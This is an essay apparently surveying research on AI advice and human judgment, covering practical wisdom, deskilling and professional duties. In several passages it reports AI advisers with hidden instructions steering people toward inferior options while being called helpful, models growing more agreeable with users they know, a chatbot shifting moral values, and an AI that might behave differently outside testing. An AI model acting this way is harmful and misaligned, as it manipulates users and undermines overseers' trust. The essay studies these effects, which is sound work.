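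Because the agent's side was random, the analysts' choices also show how little their own priorities affected the decisions. If an analyst had examined both options and preferred one for her own reasons, the coin flip should rarely have changed her choice, but it apparently did on most of these decisions. In those cases, the board received the agent's judgment when it was relying on the analyst's.

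Even when a question has no single right answer, researchers can check whether advice fits the values of the person deciding. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) builds three AI advisers from each participant's value profile. One matches both the decision those values favour and the reasons for it, one matches only the decision, and one matches only the reasons. Participants see all three respond to eight everyday dilemmas, then choose which they would consult, allow to draft a message or allow to act for them. An adviser that reaches the right decision for the wrong reasons would pass a test based on agreement alone, but could go wrong if the circumstances changed.

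Both options in the experiment were defensible, but nothing guarantees that an AI system will favour only defensible options elsewhere. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisers shifted people's preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. These were everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, so experts might do better in their own field. But people's satisfaction with advice evidently does not show whether it served them well.

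### When many people consult one model

A coin flip assigned the agent's side, so the agent pushed about half of the analysts each way and their reports still differed. In ordinary use the agent has no assigned side, and when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran it that way, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

A simple calculation shows how much this could reduce the diversity of expert opinion. Suppose unaided analysts split evenly on each of the four choices, independently of one another. Two of them will then make the same four choices one time in 16, or about 6%. Now suppose both consult an agent that always favours the same options, and each follows it 86% of the time. They will agree on any one choice about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and on all four about 33% of the time. The increase could well be smaller in practice, because real analysts would not split evenly and an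 agent without instructions to argue for a side might have less influence.

The extra agreement can mislead anyone who treats it as confirmation. If the board commissions a second report and it matches the first, the board will become more confident, even though both analysts may have taken their choices from the same agent. One person's defensible choice does little harm, but when most reports make the same choice, the other option may look like an error. Herdağdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about research on AI safety, where the people checking AI systems may rely on the same systems for their analysis.

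Uniformity has advantages too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) uses data from a project in which many teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. An earlier reanalysis had found that researchers' own attitudes to immigration were a major reason why their estimates differed. When two AI agents were told to hold an anti-immigration view, their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. If researchers' politics were distorting the answer, reducing that influence is an improvement. However, the disagreement between human teams also showed readers that the result depended on how each team had analysed the data.

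AI systems that adapt to their users could have the opposite effect. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test whether language models agree with users more when they have more information about them. The models often did. A condensed profile of the user increased agreement the most for three of the five models, although one model showed no significant change. Two analysts with such assistants might keep their different views about how to measure productivity, but neither would hear much of the argument for the other's view.

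## Practical wisdom as an account of good discretion

When the evidence leaves more than one defensible option, an official can have every fact right and still choose badly. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gave the first systematic account of what choosing well involves. He called this ability practical wisdom (*phronesis*), and in recent decades psychologists and writers on professional ethics have revived the idea to describe good professional judgment.

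### Science, craft and action

Aristotle separates practical wisdom from scientific knowledge and from craft. Scientific knowledge is about things that could not be otherwise, such as the angles of a triangle. People can prove and teach such things, but they cannot deliberate about them, because no decision would change them. Craft deals with things people can change, but it aims at a product. A builder works for the sake of the house, whereas good action is its own end. Aristotle adds that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who can't help it, but the reverse is true of practical wisdom. For example, an official who knowingly cuts off someone who deserves help is worse than one who does so by accident.

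Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthier than someone who knows only that chicken is good for you. Deliberation can therefore go wrong about either the general rule or the particular case. An official might not know that serious illness excuses a late form, or she might know it but fail to see that this claimant was seriously ill. More rules cannot remove the second kind of mistake, because somebody still has to recognise that a rule applies. Aristotle compares this recognition to seeing that a figure is a triangle. He thinks it comes only with long experience, which is why young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise.

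Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. A clever person with a bad goal is merely cunning, so he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. A good result is not enough either, because it can come from luck, as when an official keeps paying a sick man only because she misread a date.

Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from "understanding", the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about a practical matter. Understanding "only judges", while practical wisdom "issues commands". An official who reviews a recommendation and sees that it is wrong has shown understanding, but she still has to work out what to do instead.

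### Correcting a general rule

In *Of equity*, a chapter of Book V, Aristotle argues that laws have to use general terms, which do not fit every matter. The legislator therefore provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes give the wrong result. Aristotle does not blame the law or its maker for this, since the difficulty lies in the variety of human affairs. When an exception comes up, the right course is to decide as the legislator would if he were present, and as he would have written the law had he thought of the case. Aristotle compares such a decision to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of each stone.

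This test limits the official's discretion as well as allowing it, because she must ask what the rule's makers would have wanted, not what she would like. If they considered hospital patients and decided against an exception, an official who makes one is changing the rule rather than correcting it. The test works less well when the makers disagreed among themselves or left no sign of their purpose, as often happens with modern legislation.

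Software can apply a rule perfectly and still recommend the wrong thing, even when the data and code contain no errors.

### A missed deadline

Suppose a benefits office gives claimants 28 days to return a review form. Payment stops if the form is late, although an officer may make an exception for "good cause", which the rules do not define. Marsh, a claimant, returns his form on day 35, and an AI system recommends stopping his benefit. He was in hospital from day 3 to day 24. Even if the system had the hospital dates, someone would still have to decide whether his stay excused a form that arrived eleven days after he went home.

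In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (2021), Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues divide practical wisdom into four functions. They treat it as a matter of degree, so an ordinary official can have a fair amount of it.

The constitutive function is noticing what matters ethically in a situation and what response it calls for. The officer's screen shows that the form was late. She sees a scribbled apology mentioning a ward and realises that what matters is whether Marsh could have returned the form on time. She also notices that he had four days at home before the deadline, which counts against him unless he was too weak to use them.

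The integrative function is weighing conflicting values. Compassion favours continuing the payment. Fairness to the claimants who struggled to meet the deadline favours enforcing it. Honesty rules out the easiest solution, recording that the form came in a week earlier than it did. Kristjánsson and colleagues say that such values can sometimes be combined, but that sometimes one must give way, as when someone tells a white lie out of compassion. Here the officer can combine them. She phones Marsh, learns that he could barely leave his bed for a week after he got home, asks for his discharge letter, continues the payment and records her reason.

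The blueprint function is having a view of what makes a good life, including what sort of person one wants to be. This is awkward for an official, since claimants never agreed to live by her ideals. Kaldjian, Kristjánsson and McLoughlin (2026), in *Practical wisdom in medicine*, offer a narrower version that suits her better. Doctors pursue goals of care, such as curing patients or making them comfortable. Those goals serve health, which contributes to a flourishing life. Similarly, the deadline helps the office find people who no longer qualify, so that the money goes to those who need it to live decently. An officer who keeps this purpose in mind can see that cutting off Marsh, who still qualifies, would defeat it. The purpose also gives her a motive to spend twenty minutes on the case when she could accept the recommendation with one click.

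The emotional function is to bring feelings into line with the facts, which Kristjánsson and colleagues say does not mean suppressing them. Suppose the officer is annoyed because Marsh shouted at one of her colleagues. Once she learns how ill he was, most of her annoyance should go. Her unease about stopping a sick man's money is worth keeping, because it made her look at the case again. She may also worry about being blamed for an override, and she should be especially suspicious of that worry. Kristjánsson and colleagues cite the psychologist Judith Glück's observation that people tend to choose more wisely for others than for themselves, probably because feelings about themselves distort their judgment.

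### Wise and lenient officials

A lenient official would also have kept paying Marsh, but would differ from a wise official in other cases. Suppose a second claimant, who is charming and very upset, returned his form on day 35 because he was on holiday. A third spent one night in hospital and gives no other reason for the delay. The lenient official feels sorry for all three and excuses them, while a strict official excuses none. The wise official excuses Marsh, refuses the holidaymaker and asks the third claimant what happened on the other 27 days.

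A wise official takes compassion into account but does not decide a case on compassion alone. The psychologist Monika Ardelt included compassionate love in her definition of wisdom. Kristjánsson and colleagues object that she gives no reason for including compassion but leaving out other emotions, such as indignation at injustice. They also ask whether compassion would then override every other emotion or somehow have to regulate itself. On their account, the official feels pity and then considers how much of it the case warrants.

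The lenient official may also tell Marsh to forget about the form, while the wise one still makes sure that it is complete, because the office needs to know whether he qualifies. If an auditor later finds no valid form and the office demands several months' money back, Marsh will be worse off than if the official had been strict. Kaldjian and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a kind person without practical wisdom can add to the suffering she is trying to relieve.

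*Of equity* describes the equitable person as someone who takes less than he is owed even when the law is on his side. An official who waives a deadline is giving up public money, so she cannot justify the exception as generosity. She needs a reason that the rule's makers would have accepted.

### Is practical wisdom more than its component skills?

The philosopher Christian Miller, in *Challenges Facing the Appeal to Practical Wisdom in Medicine and Beyond* (2025), doubts that one trait could perform such different functions. He suggests dropping practical wisdom and assigning each function to a separate trait. He also objects that its supporters disagree about what the functions are. The psychologist Dan Lapsley has similarly argued that established psychological concepts, such as people's monitoring of their own thinking, already account for these functions.

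The dispute matters in practice because, if the skills are separate, an office could train and test each one by itself, or have software identify the relevant facts and leave only the weighing to an officer.

Kaldjian and colleagues reply that the skills depend on one another. They compare practical wisdom to playing the violin, in which the two hands do different things while the player hears, feels and interprets the music. Kristjánsson had earlier compared it to the decathlon, but a doctor's problems rarely come one after another as decathlon events do. If a patient refuses a life-saving treatment, the doctor has to consider the prognosis, the burdens of treatment and the patient's beliefs together, because she can take only one course of action.

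They also rely on survey evidence. For *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?*, McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025) gave 1,998 British adults a long questionnaire and looked at which answers tended to rise and fall together. They then checked the pattern on 997 more people in Britain and 988 in the United States. The answers formed ten groups instead of four. One can sort the ten groups under the four functions, but they did not cluster that way statistically. A model with a single general ability behind all ten did not fit either.

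The ten components were still related to one another. The two most strongly linked to the rest concerned moral identity, meaning how much morality matters to someone's sense of who they are and how actively they are trying to become better. Kaldjian and colleagues conclude that practical wisdom consists of several capacities working together. They point out that someone with a strong moral identity who seldom deliberates may become a zealot, so a component that helps one person can be dangerous in another.

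This reply concedes much of Miller's point, since it accepts that practical wisdom is not a single trait, though Kaldjian and colleagues say that no defender ever claimed it was. But correlation between the components, like that between height and weight, does not show that they form a useful whole. By their own standard, practical wisdom has to predict outcomes better than its components do individually. McLoughlin and colleagues report that adding their measure improved predictions of outcomes such as flourishing by an average of 13.7%, but they compared it with questions from a rival theory of morality, not with the ten individual components.

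The argument from cooperation is more convincing than the statistics. The officer looked into Marsh's four days at home because she was already thinking about fairness to other claimants. Software set up to look only for hospital stays might not have reported those days. An office could still divide the work, but whoever does the weighing must be able to go back for more facts.

### Treating like cases alike

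A common objection to discretion is that it makes the result depend on who handles the case. Suppose 50 claimants miss the deadline because they are in hospital. Two officers share the cases equally, and one excuses all of hers while the other excuses none, so 25 people keep their benefit and 25 lose it. Automatic enforcement would treat all 50 the same. *Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023) describes a widespread expectation that automated decisions will be more objective because prejudice, conflicts of interest and fatigue influence people. The differences among bail judges show that results do depend on who decides the case.

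Aristotle's test is a partial reply. If the officer decides the case as the rule's makers would have provided for it, her reason applies to every claimant in the same position. She should be able to state that reason, for instance as "illness prevented him from returning the form", and her colleague should either follow it or explain why his case is different. Strict enforcement has its own consistency problem, because it treats a claimant who was ill the same as one who was on holiday.

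In this example, automatic enforcement achieves equality by stopping all 50 payments, when discretion would have saved 25 of them, which seems to help no one. But the comparison changes if officers also excuse hundreds of people who simply forgot, or mostly excuse claimants who remind them of themselves. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how officials use their discretion in practice, which *Of equity* cannot establish.

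If the reason for an exception can be stated, the office could add it to the rules and let software apply it. This seems right for hospital stays, and it would end the disagreement between the two officers. But someone still has to recognise the first such case, and under a rule about illness "preventing" a reply, someone must still judge whether Marsh was well enough to post a form once he was home. Kristjánsson (2024) takes a similar view in *Aristotelian Practical Wisdom (Phronesis) as the Key to Professional Ethics in Teaching*. He thinks professional codes can set minimum standards and prohibit some conduct outright but cannot settle the difficult choices.

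### Finding out who has it

An office that wants to give its wisest officers more freedom has to identify them, and Aristotle offers little help with this. He thinks only a good person can see the right goal, which suggests that it takes practical wisdom to recognise it in others. He also recommends taking the unproved opinions of experienced people as seriously as proofs, because experience has taught them to see correctly. But a claimant who has lost her benefit could reasonably want more than an experienced officer's unproved opinion.

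McLoughlin and colleagues developed a test that takes 15 to 20 minutes. Some questions have right answers. In one, people imagine finding a wallet full of cash with the owner's identification inside, and must pick the two most relevant traits from honesty, practicality, humour and resilience. The correct answers are honesty and practicality. In other questions, people rate themselves, including on how well they handle their emotions. To check that scores were stable, the researchers tested 295 people again after two months.

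Stable scores are useful, but an office should not use them to choose its officers. People who handle their emotions badly may not know it, and job applicants would have a reason to flatter themselves. The right answers come from the researchers' own ethical framework. Picking honesty from a list is also much easier than noticing a scribbled apology at the end of a long day. The studies compared scores with other measures, such as personality and flourishing, not with how people decided real cases.

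Giving officers pairs of invented files that differ in one respect would be more informative. The decision should usually depend on whether the claimant was in hospital or on holiday, but not on whether he was polite on the phone. A lenient officer would excuse both claimants in the first pair, and an officer who cannot control her irritation would favour the polite claimant in the second. This would catch some poor judgment without requiring agreement on the difficult cases, though it would not show who handles those best.

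### Could an AI system have practical wisdom?

Koutsikouri and colleagues argue that most of what goes into human judgment cannot be transferred to automated systems. They list seven elements: openness to what one does not know, emotions, sensory perception, experience, intuition, theoretical knowledge and craft. A good emergency nurse, for example, stays alert to the possibility that a routine complaint hides something serious. They say an automated system cannot do this because it needs known data and fixed goals. In an interview for Medical Protection's *Practical wisdom in modern healthcare* (2025), the dentist Raj Rattan calls practical wisdom "computationally irreducible", meaning that code can never fully reproduce it. He mentions its sensitivity to context and competing values, but does not explain why a computer could not reproduce that sensitivity.

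The argument about missing information is weaker than it once was. MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system, asked a simulated patient about hand sanitizer to get information it had not been given. A current language model given Marsh's file could probably spot the apology, ask about his four days at home and draft much the same decision as the wise officer. That would not show how reliably the model handles stranger cases, but most officials' reliability in such cases is also uncertain.

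The best argument that machines could have practical wisdom starts from what practical wisdom does. Kaldjian and colleagues, in their reply to Lapsley, say that psychologists largely define their concepts by function. They are writing about people, but if the principle holds generally, a system that reliably noticed what mattered, weighed it well and acted accordingly would have practical wisdom, whatever it was made of. Koutsikouri and colleagues say that judgment draws on other people's experience as well as one's own, and language models learn from an enormous written record of human experience. Aristotle remarks that people call some animals practically wise because they show foresight about their own lives. This suggests the term need not be limited to humans, but it also ties practical wisdom to having a life of one's own to look after.

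The remaining arguments against AI systems having practical wisdom are about motives and feelings. For Aristotle, a just person chooses just actions for their own sake. A system that pursued whatever objective its developers set would have only cleverness. One possible answer is that people also get their first goals from others, through their upbringing. Kristjánsson and colleagues argue that reason later turns these inherited desires into new, deliberately chosen ones. Whether training can do anything similar for an AI system is an open question. If the role of emotion is to draw attention to what matters, another mechanism might do the same. If feeling pity is part of responding well to Marsh, then whether an AI system can respond well depends on whether it feels anything, and there is no agreed way to find out.

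Two people could therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is wise. Marsh would care mainly about the decision. But motives affect how far anyone can trust the next decision. Kristjánsson argues that a school cannot count on teachers to behave well consistently if they do so only because of outside incentives. Similarly, an AI system that gives excellent answers in testing might have aims that lead it to act differently in situations nobody tested.

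Aristotle considers whether people need practical wisdom if they can obey someone who has it, as patients follow a doctor's orders without studying medicine. He answers that doing just things does not make someone just unless she chooses them for their own sake. This gives the officer a reason to develop her own judgment, but Marsh receives the same payment whether or not she does. If a system's recommendations were reliably wise, she would have little reason to second-guess them for his sake. She would still need some understanding, in Aristotle's sense, to judge whether they deserved her trust.

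## How judgment is learned and how it fades

An officer who can tell when a recommendation is wrong has usually learned this by deciding cases herself. Early in her career, she stops a payment because two letters came back undelivered. A week later the claimant's sister rings to say that the claimant is in hospital, and a supervisor asks the officer why she didn't phone first. The next time, she phones, because she has made the decision herself, seen the result and had to answer for it. If an AI system handles the returned letters, or she accepts its recommendations unread, she gets through more work but doesn't learn to phone first.

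Making decisions is not enough to build judgment. Bail judges never find out how the people they jail would have behaved, which may help explain why experience did not make them better at overriding the algorithm. Where people get so little feedback, they may lose little skill when a tool takes over their routine decisions, because they were not learning much from making them.

### From habit to moral competence

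Feldman and Eisikovits have turned Aristotle's account of how people become good into an argument about AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People acquire practical judgment and the virtues by exercising them repeatedly. Someone becomes generous, for example, by deciding again and again how much to give, to whom and when, as a generous person would.
2. Much of this practice comes from ordinary decisions, many of them at work, such as whom to hire, whether to approve a loan or how severely to punish.
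3. AI systems are taking over these decisions.
4. People will therefore get less practice, and their capacity for judgment will weaken, possibly in private life as well as at work.
5. Using judgment is a large part of living well as a human being, so losing the capacity is a harm even if the AI system decides more fairly.

They conclude that "we risk innovating ourselves out of moral competence". They accept that algorithms may come to make fairer decisions than people do, so better algorithms would not resolve their worry.

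The argument holds only if nothing replaces the lost practice. Feldman and Eisikovits consider the objection that people with more free time could develop their judgment through family life, hobbies or art. They reply that the losses are happening now, while a future of secure leisure depends on good policy, and that people might spend it passively anyway.

Their suggestion that the damage could spread to private life is harder to defend. If judgment carries over between work and home, then raising children and looking after friends should help preserve it at work. If it doesn't, losses at work should stay there. The damage could spread widely only if AI also took over many private decisions, or if work provided a kind of practice that home life lacks, perhaps in deciding fairly between strangers.

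Feldman and Eisikovits also describe the case of Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun, and Forer sentenced him to 11 months, below the two-year minimum, letting him out to work during the day. A higher court required the minimum sentence. Forer imposed it and then resigned. Her own judgment had not faded, but her case suggests another way, besides deskilling, for an office to lose judgment. People who care about using their judgment may leave, and their successors never get the practice.

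### Moral deskilling and its causes

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this kind of loss moral deskilling. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, describe it as a decline in people's ability to make appropriate moral judgments, caused by relying too much on technology. Automation is one cause, and according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), Vallor and others also blame devices that capture people's attention, since distracted people get less practice at noticing what matters morally. Vallor does not think the decline is inevitable, and discusses how education, training and reflection could restore or improve moral skills.

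Ferdman (2025) argues in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* that when an officer clicks "accept", the cause lies in her surroundings rather than a lack of effort. People develop capacities such as practical wisdom slowly, through trial and error, and usually with a mentor who shows them both how to do something and why it is worth doing well. Whether they get this practice depends heavily on what their surroundings encourage. Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" when they offer few invitations to use a capacity and discourage people from looking for more. Only "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she borrows from another philosopher, could be expected to keep practising in such surroundings by willpower alone.

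In a benefits office, judgment might start to fade when software begins drafting decisions and senior staff stop talking through cases with new recruits. The recruits never see anyone handle a difficult case well, so they don't learn to admire good judgment and have little reason to want it. When they become senior staff, they can't teach it to the next recruits.

Ferdman worries about the cumulative effect of automating writing, planning and deciding all at once. She does not object to all automation. Washing machines free people from drudgery, and nobody is worse off as a person for being unable to weave baskets. Her argument is conceptual, though, and she gives no way to measure how much automation makes a workplace hostile.

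An economic model gives some support to the idea that skill can fade without anyone being lazy. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses both staff and an automated checker to find errors, and pays to keep its staff in practice. The better the checker, the less each extra unit of human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one illustration, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the organisation then stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% if it had used the weaker checker. The managers in the model foresee this loss of skill and accept it because practice is expensive. The figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace.

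Retraining staff after a failure does not help at first. If staff lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, they need to start with 37% more ability than the job requires, because 1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.

### When generative AI could strengthen judgment

In a 2026 paper, Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues propose a theory of when AI use weakens managers' practical wisdom and when it strengthens it. The paper presents a process model, not measurements. According to the University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, the researchers expect "epistemic de-skilling" when managers under intense time pressure use generative AI as a shortcut and stop asking questions, seeking other views and learning from the people they deal with.

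They expect "epistemic up-skilling" when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. A manager might ask an AI system whether to move an employee to another team and get a recommendation with little explanation. If she has to defend the move to the employee, she must work out the missing reasons herself, and may discover that the recommendation was wrong.

This is plausible, but only if the explanation has gaps and she notices them. Most analysts in the farming experiment justified their choices with arguments the AI agent had given them. As AI systems get better at explaining themselves, having to give reasons may prompt less thought, unless whoever hears the reasons asks about something the system did not cover. Time pressure and accountability also often occur together, as when an official has seven minutes for a case but still has to sign the decision. It is unclear which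 would have the stronger effect.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Deskilling includes failing to acquire an ability as well as losing one. Most experiments so far have tested whether people fail to learn.

In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked out fractions, and a random half were given an AI assistant that already had the answers. After 11 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. Among the 585 people analysed, those given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the rest. An earlier version found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it had screened out weak participants less effectively in the AI group.

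How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done similarly well on a pretest, but they chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so the drop could partly reflect less effort rather than less ability.

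*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, bears on Ferdman's point about surroundings. When the researchers lowered the price of AI help, people asked for it more often, though their characters had not changed, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

Other results are mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse when they later worked on their own, although a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the problem. It also cites Karny and colleagues, who found that AI helped people while they used it but had no detectable effect on their later skill. All of these results concern learning over short periods, which is quite different from an experienced professional losing an ability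 over years.

### Doctors after exposure to AI

Medicine has the most discussion of deskilling, but much of it consists of worries. Natali and colleagues found 22 relevant articles in a systematic review. Six were interview studies, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Four of the 22 raised the possibility that doctors' moral skills would deteriorate.

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious areas on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the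 three months after. The 19 doctors had about 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacked data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Busier doctors may have looked more quickly. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect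 if those rates had been high partly by luck.

The results with the software switched on also cast doubt on the idea that doctors lost skill. In those examinations, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only lost some unaided skill, the software should have made up for much of the loss. A change in the patients or in the pace of work would lower detection both with and without the software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that detection of advanced growths did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced growths are usually larger, so doctors who were losing skill would probably keep seeing them longest, which weakens this objection.

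A newer Norwegian study found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
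| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate when adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular AI use made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill.

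The Norwegian result is less reassuring about trainees than it seems. The inexperienced doctors' final examinations came an average of 17 months after their first, and they would probably have improved in that time anyway. No comparison group trained without AI, so the study cannot show whether doctors would have improved more without it. A three-year study of 53 doctors has a similar problem. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving at examinations without AI, while the others did not change significantly.

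In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a "signal", a term for results from a single study or from designs open to confounding. That label seems right. Experienced doctors may do worse on days without AI, but so far nobody has shown that they lose the skill permanently.

### From finding polyps to moral judgment

Finding a polyp is very different from deciding whether illness excuses Marsh's late form. A laboratory can usually confirm what the doctor found, and she gets the same kind of practice several times a day. But both tasks require noticing things. An officer who stops reading files closely might miss a scribbled apology, much as a doctor might miss a small growth at the edge of the screen. The colonoscopy studies are therefore weak evidence about whether people stop noticing what matters, and hardly any evidence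 about whether they get worse at weighing compassion against fairness or stop caring about either.

Skills also fade at different rates. Gan and Gan cite research showing that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. If moral judgment fades in the same way, long experience may protect an officer's judgment less than one would hope. But she also makes moral decisions outside work, which gives her chances to practice that most airline pilots lack.

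There is almost no direct evidence on moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* describes the literature on moral deskilling as mostly conceptual and narrative. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Their judgments shifted, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The study shows that researchers can track moral judgments over time, but a change in judgments doesn't establish a loss of skill, because someone could come to judge more strictly and still be just as good at noticing and weighing what matters.

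Gan and Gan propose checking skills by having an organisation introduce a tool in stages, in random order, and repeatedly test staff without it. A benefits agency could adapt this design to test judgment directly. Every six months, officers from offices with and without the tool would decide the same invented files unaided. Some files would hide a morally important fact, such as a hospital stay mentioned in a margin. Others would come in pairs that differ only in the claimant's manners. Reviewers who did not know which officers had the tool would score whether each officer noticed the hidden fact, treated like cases alike and gave reasons that fitted the case.

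If officers normally notice the hidden fact in 60% of files, the study would need nearly 400 files in each group to detect a fall to 50%, and more in practice because one officer's answers tend to resemble each other. It would also need to test new recruits separately, since they may never acquire the skill. Testing some officers again after several weeks without the tool would help distinguish lost ability from lapsed attention. Adding dilemmas from family life would test Feldman and Eisikovits's claim that the damage spreads.

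### Can the freed time go to harder cases?

The usual reply to worries about deskilling is that people can spend the time they save on harder cases and so get better practice. Something like this may have happened in the Colorado trial, where access to a score seemed to help most in harder cases.

Automating easy cases does not create more hard ones. Suppose ten officers share 10,000 cases a year, of which 500 are hard. If software takes over 8,000 easy cases, each officer still sees 50 hard ones, though she has more time for each. If the agency then cuts its staff to four, each remaining officer sees 125 hard cases and may become very good at them, while the six who left get no practice. Feldman and Eisikovits think staff cuts are the more likely outcome, because companies buy the technology largely to save on labour.

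The reply also works better for experienced staff than for beginners. Natali and colleagues quote a worry that if AI handles all the simpler samples, future pathologists will no longer be "facile with the majority of lesions". People learn what normal looks like from routine cases, and they need to know this before they can recognise an exception. The hotline workers in Allegheny County who disregarded many wrong scores had learned the job before the tool existed. Their successors will not get the same practice unless someone gives them cases to decide without the tool.

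Some industries already require practice by law. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A benefits agency could set a similar minimum for cases decided without AI, but it would have to guess the number, because no one has measured how much practice people need to maintain their moral judgment.

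## What professional codes and the law require of the person who signs

A doctor, lawyer or benefits officer who signs a decision that an AI system recommended has much vaguer duties than an American reactor operator, who must work a set number of shifts to stay in practice. Professional codes make her responsible for the decision, while its treatment under data protection law depends on whether she genuinely took part in it. Neither gives her much guidance for when she disagrees with the recommendation.

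### Professional codes

Professional bodies have mostly extended older duties to cover AI. A professional must be competent, exercise independent judgment, be candid with the people who rely on that judgment, and be loyal to the client or patient.

Lawyers have some of the most detailed guidance. The American Bar Association's Model Rules require a lawyer to use independent professional judgment and give candid advice. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the association's ethics committee explained how the rules apply to generative AI. A lawyer must understand a tool's limits and verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. If she uses it to summarise a large set of contracts, she need not read them all if she has tested the tool on some of them and found the summaries accurate. She may not rely on the tool alone for work that calls for professional judgment. She must also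 check whatever she files in court, including the citations, and consult her client when an AI output will influence a significant decision in the case. The opinion is advisory because state authorities discipline lawyers.

British doctors have more general duties. Under the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* (2024), a doctor may propose a treatment only when she knows enough about the patient's health and is satisfied that the treatment will meet the patient's needs, so she may not approve a recommendation unread. The World Medical Association's international code (2022) requires doctors to exercise independent judgment and forbids them to change a sound medical judgment because of instructions that conflict with medical considerations. A manager's order to always follow the software would be such an instruction. But the software's recommendation may be good medical evidence,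 and the code leaves the doctor to decide how much weight to give it.

Loyalty is harder to define in social work. The US National Association of Social Workers' code makes clients' interests primary, but lets duties to society or the law come first on limited occasions, such as when a worker must report child abuse. A hotline worker deciding whether to investigate a family has obligations to both the parent and the child, so she cannot decide whether to follow a high risk score on loyalty alone. The code is firmer that employers' policies and orders should not interfere with ethical practice. Although this does not give her more time to read the file, it would apply to an instruction to accept every recommendation.

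The judiciary's guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, advises against using AI for legal analysis. Judges must check the accuracy of anything they use and are personally responsible for material produced in their name.

Many American criminal courts receive risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that sentencing judges may consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

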